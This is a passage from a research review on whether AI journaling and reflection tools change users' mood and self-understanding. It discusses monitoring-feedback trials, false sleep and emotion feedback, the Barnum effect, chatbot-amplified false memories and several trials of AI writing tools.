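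Bastiaansen and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the two trials disagree. Patients who received feedback improved by similar amounts in both, but the comparison groups differed. Depression barely changed in Kramer's comparison group, which received usual treatment, but fell in the ZELF-i comparison group, whose patients were also getting psychotherapy. Feedback on patterns may therefore help in some of the same ways as therapy and add little for people who already have a therapist. Only 57% of the ZELF-i patients who answered a later question had discussed their reports in therapy, so feedback might also help more if therapists used it. *Personalized ESM monitoring and feedback to support psychological treatment for depression* (Riese, von Klipstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of a trial that builds personalised monitoring and feedback into treatment.

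Many people who use AI journals have no therapist, like most of Kramer's patients, but receive automatic reports, like the ZELF-i patients. Neither trial shows what happens when someone without a therapist receives only automatic reports.

The ZELF-i reports also drew on better data than most journals contain. Patients answered fixed questions at five set times a day, so the data covered ordinary afternoons as well as the bad evenings when people might choose to write. If reports based on such data did not relieve depression, there is little reason to expect a summary of irregular journal entries to do so just by identifying a pattern. An AI tool might do better by discussing the pattern with the user or helping them decide what to do next, but researchers would have to test that.

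Even so, the reports may have helped in ways the trial did not measure. Of the ZELF-i patients who completed the programme, 86% would recommend it. Daily records can also preserve what people forget or misremember. In *Identifying Symptom Dynamics and Profiles of Subgroups at Risk for Major Depression*, Chung and Park (2026) asked Korean adults every day for two weeks which symptoms they had, then asked them to recall their symptoms over the whole period. Their recollections accounted for only 35.5% of the variation in their daily reports. A chart could correct such memories, but neither feedback trial tested whether patients understood themselves more accurately or became attached to one explanation of their depression.

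The ZELF-i trial also shows why an app company should be careful about crediting its app when frequent users improve. Patients who answered at least 75% of the prompts became less depressed than those who answered fewer, but patients who received no prompts fell between the two groups. So answering most of the prompts probably indicated that a patient was already likely to improve, rather than causing the improvement.

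### A small average effect can hide harm

Four of the 55 patients assigned to the ZELF-i version about negative thinking dropped out because answering the questions affected them negatively, compared with none of the 55 assigned to the version about activities. This fits the experiments in which rumination worsened low moods, but the numbers are small. If both versions were equally likely to cause such dropouts, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight.

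The trial's average results could not have revealed such harm. If 7% of patients got worse by half a standard deviation and the rest were unaffected, the average would move by less than 0.04 standard deviations, far too little for a trial of this size to detect. The lack of an average effect is therefore good evidence that monitoring does not seriously harm most people, but it does not rule out harm to a vulnerable minority.

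People's own accounts suggest that monitoring affects them in different ways. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, 58 people gave feedback after 21 days of answering questions about suicidal thoughts. Thirteen said their mood had improved after answering, and thirteen said it had got worse. These were separate questions, so some people may have said both. People can also misjudge what changed their mood.

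*The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* (Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 studies that collected interviews and other feedback from a total of 457 participants. Many people found monitoring helpful. Some became more aware of good moments they usually took for granted, and others felt reassured that a bad day was just a bad day. But many also described negative effects, such as unwelcome reminders of their illness or the risk of becoming obsessed with a tracker. These studies can show which harms occur, but not how common they are or whether they last.

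One participant felt fairly good while filling in a questionnaire, but the results indicated a much worse mood. "This would make me doubt my ability to assess my inner state," the person said, and that doubt then lowered their mood. In this case, the harm came from the score, not the recording. A tool could also undermine self-knowledge this way even when its questions are harmless, because a questionnaire total is not necessarily a better guide to someone's present mood than their own judgment. Experiments that give people false sleep scores or other slanted feedback can test this more directly.

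To find out who is harmed by monitoring, researchers could give each person several weeks with monitoring and several without, in random order, and measure mood in the same brief way at the end of each week. Someone who repeatedly felt worse in the monitoring weeks would probably be better off without it, whatever the average effect across participants.

An app's own mood data cannot show how monitoring affects mood, because people who quit stop supplying ratings. Suppose 100 users have an average mood of 6 out of 10, and the ten whose mood has dropped to 3 delete the app. The remaining users' average rises to 6.3, although nobody feels better.

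## Experiments in which people are told something about themselves

The person in the mood-monitoring studies who blamed a drop in mood on a questionnaire score might have felt worse anyway. Researchers can test whether such feedback is responsible by choosing at random what to tell people. Most of these experiments predate AI journals. Many used invented feedback, so they also show how much people will believe claims about themselves that have no basis in their lives.

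### Feedback about emotions

People sweat slightly more when they are excited or afraid. A sensor that measures how well their skin conducts electricity can therefore detect arousal, but not whether it is pleasant. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested whether giving people an interpretation of this signal would change how they judged their own emotions. Sixty-four people worked on reasoning problems while holding a sensor, and a smartwatch vibrated when their skin conductance rose. The researchers told one group that the vibrations meant they were "alert and engaged", told another that they meant they were "stressed", and gave a third no interpretation.

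The interpretation significantly influenced how people said they felt. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overruled their own judgment because they believed the sensor could detect emotions they couldn't. *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (Hollis, 2018), a dissertation on the same kind of system, quotes one participant who thought it "could tell me about an emotion I don't know that I am feeling". In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively, and the main attraction was understanding themselves better. People who are unsure what they feel may therefore be the most eager to use such a tool, and according to Bem's theory they are also the most likely to believe it.

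With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Experiments this small tend to overestimate the effects they find. Some participants may have just repeated the word they had been given, without feeling any different. "Stressed" may also have been true, since many people find reasoning problems stressful.

Interpreting bodily signals favourably can help people under pressure. In 2016, Jean Costa and colleagues gave people facing a public-speaking task a wristband that vibrated slowly, and those who believed they were feeling their own heartbeat were less anxious. Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues (2010) told students that arousal can improve performance, and the students did better on a practice maths exam. If a user writes "my heart was racing before the talk" and an AI tool replies about anxiety, the user may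 not notice the other plausible interpretation, that the arousal could help them perform.

Hollis later gave 139 students a maths test with the same sensor and watch, but told all of them that a vibration meant stress. Some students were told that the system was meant to reduce stress, with or without a breathing exercise, and others that it was meant to help them learn about themselves. The control group was not told a purpose. Anxiety rose by about 5 points on a scale from 10 to 40, with no significant difference between groups. Students in the self-knowledge group felt more successful at meeting the system's aim and were more interested in seeing their data.

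This experiment was not a failed replication of the first, because the meaning of the signal never varied. Hollis suggests that people defer to a system more readily about what they feel than about what they ought to feel. One student found the vibrations "patronizing", like a reminder of how badly the test was going. If Hollis is right, users might ignore an AI journal's advice to be more positive but still accept its claim that they have been unhappy. Hollis also ran a three-week trial of a mood tracker, in which one user wrote, "I didn't realize I was as unhappy as I am."

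### Believing a random meter

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge supposedly showed an algorithm's rating of how positive their writing was. Unlike the skin sensor, the gauge measured nothing and moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters.

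The median rating of the gauge's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Many people tested it by typing emotional words, but this didn't help them judge it. One saw the gauge rise after "father" and again after "trust", and concluded that it recognised family and trust as good things. If each word was equally likely to move the gauge up or down, one tester in four would see two such rises in a row. When the gauge seemed wrong, people often excused it, for instance by saying they hadn't written enough for it to work with.

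Three participants wrote as if the gauge could detect a real mood that their words didn't show. One had listed mostly minor problems and some pleasant events, so a neutral reading would have matched the text. The gauge gave a random reading that happened to be very negative, and the participant explained that the week had been emotionally hard. This kind of reasoning makes the gauge almost impossible to refute, because a reading that doesn't match the text can still be taken as correct about something deeper. A user could defend an AI journal's claim about a pattern in the same way, by deciding that it had revealed something she had been hiding from herself.

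Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and four of them came from the researchers' own contacts. But Springer and colleagues describe similar reactions to KnowMe, a program that Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues tested in 2015. It wrote a short description of people's personalities based on their social media posts. Users could correct the description but hesitated to, even where they disagreed with it or felt it showed them in a bad light. "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am," one remarked. KnowMe used real data, so some deference was reasonable, but it's harder to justify leaving a description uncorrected after deciding it is wrong.

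### When people trust themselves instead

People do not always accept what they are told about themselves. In a small field study of smartwatches, *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), users who felt certain of their emotions trusted themselves over the watch. Even so, readings that were worse than they expected sometimes worried them. Readings that were better than expected cheered some people up, but a few felt that the watch had dismissed their bad feelings. In an earlier study of stress tracking that the paper discusses, readings that contradicted people's experience led to mistrust, and some people stopped using their devices.

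Certainty about their own feelings could explain why these users resisted the feedback when Hollis's participants were swayed by it. People who have just had an argument know that they are upset, whereas those working on a puzzle may have no clear feeling to compare with the feedback. But the smartwatch study didn't assign people to be certain or uncertain, and those who trust their feelings may also be more sceptical of gadgets. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people to rate their certainty before they see any feedback, then randomly vary how much the feedback differs from their own account.

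Resistance is a disadvantage when the feedback is right. Hollis notes that users of self-tracking tools prefer positive information and tend to doubt the accuracy of negative results. Someone who dismisses every unwelcome claim won't be misled by the false ones, but she also won't learn that she interrupts people or drinks more than she thought.

Feedback can also change what people write without changing what they believe about themselves. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025) tested dashboards that showed the emotional tone of people's own draft comments or of other people's messages. In the main study, 103 people joined a simulated online discussion about abortion. The dashboards made users more aware of their emotions and modestly reduced hate speech, but users also expressed more anger, fear and sadness. An AI journal that shows a mood reading while people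 write could have a similar effect, and its weekly summary would then partly reflect their reactions to the reading.

### False and genuine reports about sleep

Sleep is a useful test case because people know little about what happened while they slept, so they have good reason to believe a device. Researchers can also compare people's reports with sensor recordings.

In 2018, Gavriloff and colleagues gave people with insomnia false reports about their sleep, supposedly based on data from a wrist sensor. Those who received bad reports rated themselves as sleepier, more tired and functioning worse during the day than those who received good ones. Because the study compared bad reports with good ones, the good reports may have helped as much as the bad ones harmed.

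Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, tested false feedback on people who described themselves as good sleepers. Participants kept a sleep diary for a week, then received an email with a score supposedly calculated from it. Some were congratulated on scoring 92 out of 100, while others got a sad face and a score of 22. Among the 46 people in the analysis, the low score had no significant effect on racing thoughts before bed, on anxiety or on sleep over the next week.

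Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may have a buffer against bad news about their sleep. But their participants don't look like especially healthy sleepers. They averaged 9.3 on the standard sleep questionnaire, where a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep. According to their diaries, they slept for less than 80% of their time in bed in the first week. An earlier experiment also casts doubt on the buffer. In 2014, Christina Draganich and Kristi Erdal used a sham measurement to tell ordinary students that they had slept well or badly the night before. Those told they had slept badly did worse on a demanding test of mental arithmetic.

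A more likely explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Gavriloff's and Draganich's participants were told how they had supposedly slept the night before, and their mood or performance was measured that same day. Most people feel tired at some point in an afternoon, and a bad report gives them a reason to notice it and something to blame it on. Robson and colleagues instead looked for changes over the following nights, after a single email that people may have barely glanced at. Their groups of 21 and 25 were also too small to rule out a moderate effect, since a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

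The source of the score may matter too. A sensor could plausibly detect something that a sleeper doesn't know, whereas Robson's score was presented only as a summary of the participants' own diaries. Someone who had written down seven and a half hours of sleep had good grounds to dismiss a score of 22. An AI journal also usually relies only on what its user has written, but its fluent explanations may make it appear to draw on more than that, as the random gauge did.

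Genuine feedback produced a better result in a larger trial, reported in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve insomnia?* (Spina, Andrillon and colleagues, 2023). The trial randomly assigned 113 people with insomnia symptoms to one of two five-week programmes. Everyone wore a Fitbit, and most also used a headband that recorded brain activity. In the feedback group, a trainee psychologist explained why diaries and sensors often disagree and went through each person's data with them. Participants in this group could then see their Fitbit results every day and received a weekly report comparing these with their diary. The control group received general education about sleep and could not see their sensor data.

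At the end, the feedback group scored 2.0 points lower on a 28-point insomnia scale (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6), or about half a standard deviation. They also reported less sleep disturbance. The groups did not clearly differ in anxiety, depression or daytime impairment. The feedback session was about half an hour longer than the control session, and participants knew which programme they were in, so attention and expectations may explain some of the benefit.

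The content of the feedback probably helped. At the start, participants thought they slept 39 minutes less per night than the Fitbit recorded, so for many of them the data were good news. Some said afterwards that their sleep might not be as bad as they remembered. The people with insomnia who received Gavriloff's bad reports got the opposite message, and nobody helped them put it in perspective. The trial had no group that saw the sensor data without guidance, so it can't show how much the guidance contributed.

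Spina and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments by Nicole Tang and Allison Harvey. In the second, 48 people with insomnia were told that people often misjudge their sleep. Half were only told this, while the others also saw it in their own data and calculated how far off they had been. Insomnia symptoms and distress about sleep fell more in the group that did the calculation. An AI tool could do something similar by showing a user nine of her entries and asking her to count the dinners she skipped before it suggests a pattern.

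However, the feedback group in Spina's trial did not end up with more accurate beliefs, at least as measured by agreement with the Fitbit. The gap between diary and Fitbit shrank to about 15 minutes in both groups, although symptoms improved more with feedback. Fitbits are also an imperfect standard, because they tend to overestimate sleep in people with insomnia.

Feedback may work better when it is more immediate. In 1992, Downey and Bonnet woke people with insomnia 27 times a night, had them guess whether they had been asleep, and told them the answer. Their estimates of their sleep moved closer to the laboratory recordings. Each guess had a clear answer, which a journal can rarely provide about why someone felt hurt.

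### The Barnum effect

People can also accept a description because it would fit almost anyone. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer had 39 students fill in a personality questionnaire and promised each an individual profile. A week later he gave them all the same 13 statements, most from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Another described the reader as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated the profile about 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their personality.

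Psychologists later named this the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate and specific to oneself. The statements did fit the students, since most people are critical of themselves at times, but the students mistook this for evidence that the questionnaire had revealed something about them in particular. Forer called this the "fallacy of personal validation" and warned clinicians not to judge a personality test by whether clients agree with the results.

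Later experiments found that people accept a description more readily if they think it was written for them, and usually if it is flattering. C. R. Snyder found in 1974 that people rated the same horoscope as more accurate when they were told it was based on their exact date of birth than when they were told it was for people in general. An AI journal has far more personal material than a date of birth, so its users have more reason to expect an individual description, whether or not they get one.

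In 2024, a popular prompt asked ChatGPT to tell users something about themselves that they might not know, based on all their interactions. Many people shared the answers online and called them remarkably perceptive. Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT could not search old conversations at the time, so it could use only the current chat and a short list of stored notes. He saw the result as a pseudo-horoscope, in which a few true details made general praise look like insight. For example, a note that someone writes software and bakes bread could become a claim that they balance logic with creativity, which few people would dispute even if they did neither.

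Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, tested people's belief in fictitious AI predictions. They asked 238 people to complete sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. Each person then read made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, from astrology and from personality psychology. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive either positive or negative predictions.

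People who received positive predictions generally found them convincing. Among women with a bachelor's degree, the researchers' reference group, the AI prediction scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity. The personality prediction scored about the same, and the astrological one scored 0.7 points lower. People also rated the AI prediction slightly higher for how personal it was than for validity, but 0.9 points lower for reliability than for validity. So they could feel that a prediction was about them while doubting its source.

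People rated negative predictions 1.2 points lower for validity, just below the middle of the scale. All the predictions were invented, so the negative ones were no less accurate. People apparently judged bad news more strictly, or noticed that a prediction didn't match their view of themselves only when it was negative.

Those who found the astrological and personality predictions believable also tended to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that people treat AI predictions somewhat like superstition. They also estimate that someone at the top of the paranormal belief scale would rate the AI prediction about 1.6 points more valid than someone at the bottom. Analytical thinkers were no more sceptical than others. But some people give high ratings to everything, and each person received predictions that were all positive or all negative, so part of the link between ratings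 of the different predictions may have nothing to do with superstition.

The experiment also had no genuine predictions for comparison, so it shows that people can believe baseless claims from an AI system, but not whether they can tell those claims from well-founded ones. It did not test whether anyone came to see themselves as a better or worse investor.

The preference for good news may not protect people who already think badly of themselves. According to William Swann's self-verification theory, people look for feedback that confirms their existing view of themselves, even when that view is unfavourable. In experiments that Swann and colleagues published in 1992, depressed people were more inclined than others to seek negative feedback. A user who already believed they pushed people away might take the same description in an AI tool's output as confirmation, even if other users might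 reject it.

A company could test for the Barnum effect by showing users two reports, their own and a stranger's, with names and recognisable events removed, and asking which one is theirs. If the reports are no better than horoscopes, about half the users will choose correctly. If 100 users were guessing, 60 or more would be right less than 3% of the time.

### False memories and borrowed ideas

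A tool might also change people's memories of the events their self-narratives are built on. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions about it in a survey, and others in conversation with a chatbot. Five of the questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. One version of the chatbot used an LLM to reply to each answer and reinforced the mistakes. A control group answered no misleading questions before the memory test.

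People who talked to the LLM chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who took the survey, and more than three times as many as the control group. About 36% of their responses to the misleading questions were wrong. A week later they had about as many false memories as before, and were still more confident in them than the control group. Since the survey group had answered the same misleading questions, the chatbot's replies must have contributed to the difference. This resembles the German experiments on saying and believing, in which people's memories shifted only after they learned that their listener had understood them.

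But these people were remembering strangers in a short video, and wrongly recalling a car doesn't change what sort of person someone thinks she is. The researchers also built the chatbot to mislead, whereas a journaling tool would usually introduce errors by accident. People have more to check a false claim against when it concerns their own lives, but they sometimes believe it anyway. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 adults, with the help of relatives, that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. About a quarter came to remember at least part of this invented event. In a 2023 replication by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, 35% of 123 people did. A chatbot has no memories of the user's childhood, so it may be less persuasive than a relative.

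People can also forget which ideas were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say which ideas and texts had involved AI. They made more mistakes about work they had done with the chatbot, especially when only the idea or only the text had come from it.

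Conversations about oneself often mix the user's and the chatbot's contributions in the same way. If a chatbot explains a user's behaviour by something she said about her childhood, a month later she may remember the explanation as her own and have less reason to question it. But Zindulka's participants were working on set tasks, and the experiment measured only whether they remembered the source. People can believe or reject an idea whether or not they remember that a chatbot suggested it.

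An older experiment did measure a change in people's view of themselves. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. The researchers then revealed that they had decided the scores in advance. Students who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than students who had received low ones. One explanation is that students had already thought of reasons for their scores, such as being sensitive to other people's feelings, and kept believing those reasons after learning the scores were invented. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such beliefs can persist.

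This suggests deleting a mistaken note from an AI tool's memory may not remove the belief it left behind. A user who has spent a month finding examples of her "avoidant" behaviour will still have those examples. She may need to know what the claim was based on and reconsider the events she has since used to support it. The 1975 experiment concerned one narrow skill and lasted a single session, so it can't show how strongly a month of claims about someone's patterns of behaviour would affect her beliefs about her character.

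Researchers could have a chatbot suggest to people that they have a randomly chosen preference about something unimportant, such as whether to plan their weekends. Several weeks later, they could reveal that the preference was chosen at random and check whether people still believed they had it.

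## Trials and experiments with AI writing and reflection tools

The feedback experiments gave people a reading or a label, such as a sleep score. AI reflection tools also ask questions and reply, and researchers have begun to compare them with other ways of reflecting. Most of these studies measured how happy, anxious or depressed people felt. Only one reported a result for rumination, and none tested whether people paid more attention to their symptoms. In a few, researchers also asked people how they saw themselves, usually as a secondary question.

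### AI help compared with writing alone

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared chatting with an AI to journaling in 527 American adults. The 193 people in the journaling group wrote for about a minute on each of a list of topics, including gratitude, guilt and a time they had felt very low. The other 334 had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on topics from almost the same list. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each topic. The chat group was happier than the journaling group on nine of the twelve shared topics, and its advantage was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones. Three of the seven researchers worked at Google DeepMind, part of a company that sells chatbots.

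The journal entries averaged only 12 words, so this was a poor test of journaling. The timing also favoured the chatbot. The journalers rated their happiness about a minute after recalling something painful, while the chatters had about five minutes to recover. Heffner and colleagues chose the topics at random but do not report assigning people to the two groups at random. The chatters were older on average (45 against 37), and fewer of them were women (43% against 62%). However, the chatbot's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and depression. The chatters' opening messages also closely matched the journal entries in length and tone, which suggests the groups differed little before the chatbot replied.

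People seem to have taken on some of the chatbot's cheerfulness. The chatbot partly matched their tone but was more positive than they were in 90% of cases, and on negative topics their messages became more positive as the chat went on. The tone of the chatbot's last message helped predict the tone of the user's next one, even after the researchers accounted for the user's last message. But on positive topics, people became slightly less positive although the chatbot's tone hardly changed. The questions may partly explain both changes, because asking about someone's worst moment or perfect day calls for an extreme first answer, and later messages will probably be more ordinary whoever replies.

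The results also allow a rough check of the belief-amplification model's loop between user and chatbot. From one message to the next, users kept about 21% of any departure from their usual tone and took on about 35% of the chatbot's. The chatbot kept 18% of its own and took on 35% of theirs. In the simplified version of the loop, *pq* is 0.12, far below the 0.65 needed for growth, so an unusually gloomy or cheerful tone should fade. But beliefs about oneself last longer than the tone of a message. If a user kept 90% of a belief from one round to the next, and a chatbot with a memory kept 90% of its side, the threshold for growth would be only 0.01.

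Chatting may therefore cheer people up for a few minutes after they discuss something hard. Heffner and colleagues did not ask whether people understood the event better or were still thinking about it an hour later.

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI help for 401 adults writing about gratitude. Participants wrote for at least 15 minutes, either a private reflection or a letter to someone they appreciated. About half, chosen at random, received an open question from an AI assistant whenever they stopped typing for 20 seconds. The others saw suggested next words after pausing for about one second. Life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings all rose with both kinds of help. The balance of positive over negative feelings improved only with text suggestions, by about one point on a scale from −24 to 24.

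The experiment had no group that wrote without AI, so the improvements may have come entirely from writing about gratitude. The comparison between the two kinds of help is also imperfect, because 16% of the people in the question group who commented said the assistant was offline, showed errors or never appeared.

People who accepted a larger share of the text suggestions felt less strongly that the writing was their own (a correlation of −0.43) and felt less in control of it. They may have been right, since more of their text did come from the AI. It would be more worrying if they had adopted the AI's account of what mattered to them and believed it was their own. They also liked the tool more, but their well-being did not improve more than other users' did. A company that judged its tool by how many suggestions people accepted might therefore measure convenience rather than benefit.

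Bui and colleagues also measured one aspect of self-view, using a questionnaire about how grateful people generally are. Scores were higher after the session than before it. A lasting trait is unlikely to change in 15 minutes, but people may have taken their own writing as evidence that they were grateful, as Bem's theory predicts. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

*Actor's Note* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared writing with AI-written questions to unaided writing. For two weeks, 29 Korean actors kept a journal in the voice of a character they were rehearsing. After two days without AI, they spent six days with the questions and six without, in random order. With the questions, they started writing sooner and found writing less demanding. Their entries were not longer, but they contained more first-person pronouns and more negative emotion words, each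 by about half a standard deviation.

People with depression also tend to use more of both, but these actors were writing as someone else, and some questions encouraged such language, such as one about what the character most regretted. The analysis also treated the 371 entries as independent, though only 29 people wrote them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, the questions probably influenced what the actors wrote, much as MindScape's goal-setting prompts did with students. The actors edited the questions for only 16% of the AI-assisted entries. Those who had the AI questions first tended to say that they later remembered them and thought of similar ones themselves. A tool that often asks "why" could therefore influence how people question themselves when they aren't using it.

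*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues that comes closer to testing a change in self-narrative. The researchers randomly assigned people to reflect on their careers over ten days, either by talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o or by answering a fixed series of questions alone. Both groups chose a goal, planned steps towards it and imagined their future selves. The trial ran first with college students and then with a larger online sample. People who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans than those who reflected alone.

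This could be a benefit or a harm. A student who had settled on law to please her parents might be better off with some doubt, while another might lose confidence in a good plan. The AI conversations may also have changed little, and reflecting without the AI may have strengthened the other group's commitment. Those who worked alone finished each activity by summarising their main themes, and putting an idea into words can make people believe it more firmly. To separate these explanations, a trial would need to have the AI group write the same summaries.

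### Regression to the mean

Some early evidence came from studies with no comparison group. In 2024, Subigya Nepal and colleagues reported that 20 students' positive feelings rose by 7% and their negative feelings fell by 11% over eight weeks of using MindScape, the journaling app whose entries Mehjabin and colleagues later reanalysed. But the study could not show that the journal caused these changes.

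One reason is regression to the mean. People who have an extreme score on one occasion tend to have a less extreme one the next time, because an unusually high score partly reflects a bad week or chance. If the average score in a population is *m*, and scores on two occasions have a correlation of *ρ* and the same spread, someone who first scores *x* can be expected to score

*m* + *ρ*(*x* − *m*)

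on the second occasion. For example, suppose the average on a depression scale is 8, people download a journaling app when they score 14, and the correlation is 0.6. Their expected score a few weeks later is 11.6, so they improve by 2.4 points even if the app does nothing. On a scale with a standard deviation of 6 points, that is an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, several times the average benefit of expressive writing.

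A randomised comparison group solves the problem of regression to the mean, because its members regress by the same amount on average. Individual users have no such group, so someone who opens an app on a terrible evening and feels better by the weekend can easily credit the app.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Three controlled studies followed people for longer. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app that combines a chatbot, suggested activities and a weekly AI-written report on mood trends. Milham, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Journaling Enables Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Phenotyping and Real-time Risk Monitoring at Scale*, tested a mobile journaling platform. *Large Language Model–Based Intervention for Emotion Regulation and Rumination Among University Students* (2026) describes a small study of structured sessions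 with ChatGPT.

| | Flourish | Journaling platform | ChatGPT sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 486 US students | 507 young adults with mild to moderate anxiety and depression symptoms | 30 university students |
| Comparison | Waiting list | Control group | No intervention |
| Length | Six weeks | Eight weeks, with a follow-up a month later | Eight sessions, with a follow-up after three months |
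| Main result | More positive feelings (0.33 standard deviations at week six); no clear effect on negative feelings, depression or anxiety | Slightly less anxiety (0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations), not significant after correction for multiple tests | Rumination fell from 50.7 to 35.8 points with the sessions |
| Bearing on self-view | Students rated their own resilience and mindfulness | None reported | None reported |

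Flourish is the closest of the three to a commercial AI journal. Cachia and colleagues asked students to use it at least two days a week, and estimated that students spent roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week on it. Compared with the waiting list, students with the app also reported less loneliness, a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience. All six significant results favoured the app, but their *p*-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight main outcomes. Students also knew whether they had received the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

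Loneliness fell over the term both among Flourish users and on the waiting list, so without this comparison group, the app would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement among its users. Mindfulness stayed level among app users but declined on the waiting list, a benefit that would not have shown up in a study of app users alone.

The trial provides almost no evidence about pattern claims. When students described their experience of the app, 22% credited the chatbot with a benefit and only 1% credited the weekly reports. Cachia and colleagues evaluated the app as a whole, so the benefits of activities such as thanking a friend could have hidden the harm from a report.

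Milham and colleagues recruited people who already had symptoms. Some of them would probably have improved anyway, so the control group was essential. The small reduction in anxiety is similar to Guo's estimate of 0.12 standard deviations for expressive writing. With 507 people split evenly between two groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more. The trial was therefore too small to settle whether the benefit was real.

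Milham and colleagues describe using AI to analyse journal entries for signs of distress and risk, not to reply to the writers. Their result is therefore evidence about digital journaling, not about whether AI feedback helps. The entries also give a reason for caution in judging a tool by changes in mood. Anxious or agitated moods lasted the shortest time, and signs of risk were most common late at night and in the early hours. Someone who first opens a journal while agitated at one in the morning will probably be calmer at her next entry, whatever the software does.

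The 30-student study is the only one of the three to report results for rumination. Fifteen students had eight sessions with ChatGPT on topics including mindfulness, problem-solving and how to avoid slipping back into rumination, while the other fifteen received nothing. Rumination fell by 15 points on a scale from 22 to 88, and the benefit lasted three months.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start. Students who had just learned how to stop ruminating would also have known which answers showed progress. The reported figures also imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the students' rumination scores before and after the sessions. That is higher than the correlation usually found when people simply fill in the same questionnaire twice, and it would mean nearly everyone improved by a similar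 amount. Even if the result is correct, it concerns a structured course in coping skills, and an open-ended journal with prompts about a user's worst day could have the opposite effect.

Other researchers have added AI comments to established psychological treatments. People who take an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy without a therapist often give up, and benefit less than those who have guidance. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) therefore used a three-group trial to study whether AI feedback helps people with depression stay engaged and get better. Because the feedback was part of a structured treatment, the trial did not test the effect of an AI journal interpreting someone's life.

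*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* describes a trial with six groups. Over nine weeks, some patients received comments from therapists, and others received comments that an AI model had drafted and a psychologist had reviewed. The researchers also randomly varied whether patients believed that a human or an AI had written the comments. One of the other two groups took the course without comments, and the other waited for treatment. This design can separate the effect of what the comments say from the effect of who patients think wrote them. The same method could test Osler's theory that people defer to chatbots partly because they see them as impartial machines. If she is right, people should accept a pattern claim more readily when they think an AI wrote it.

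### Comfort, questions and belief

The effect of an AI tool also depends on the feedback it gives. In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) asked 389 Chinese-speaking adults, mostly students, to imagine a setback and a harsh thought about it. In one scenario, a friend had not answered a message, and the thought was that the friend might not care about them. Participants rated how much they believed the thought and how bad they felt, both on seven-point scales. They then read one of four kinds of short text, which an AI model had drafted and the researchers had edited, and repeated the ratings. Finally, they wrote a more balanced thought, which two coders scored from 0 to 3 without knowing which text the person had read.

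| Text | Change in belief | Change in negative feelings | Quality of the new thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| General remarks about stress | −0.29 | −0.25 | 1.40 |
| Empathy | −0.58 | −0.74 | 1.80 |
| Questions about the evidence | −0.77 | −0.51 | 2.02 |
| Empathy, then questions | −1.00 | −0.83 | 2.34 |

Empathy alone relieved bad feelings more than questions alone did, but weakened the belief less. People found the questions more preachy and pressuring when no empathy came first. A user's immediate relief is therefore a poor measure of whether she has reconsidered a thought.

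Participants only imagined waiting for a friend's reply, and a thought that someone has held about themselves for years will probably be harder to change. Participants also gave their second ratings right after reading texts that, in two of the four groups, encouraged them to doubt the thought. Some may have reported less belief because they could tell that this was the aim. A weaker belief is also not always more accurate. Friends do sometimes lose interest, and the scenario did not specify whether this one had. A tool that weakened every unpleasant thought would make some users' beliefs less accurate.

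### Shifts that fade and memories that last

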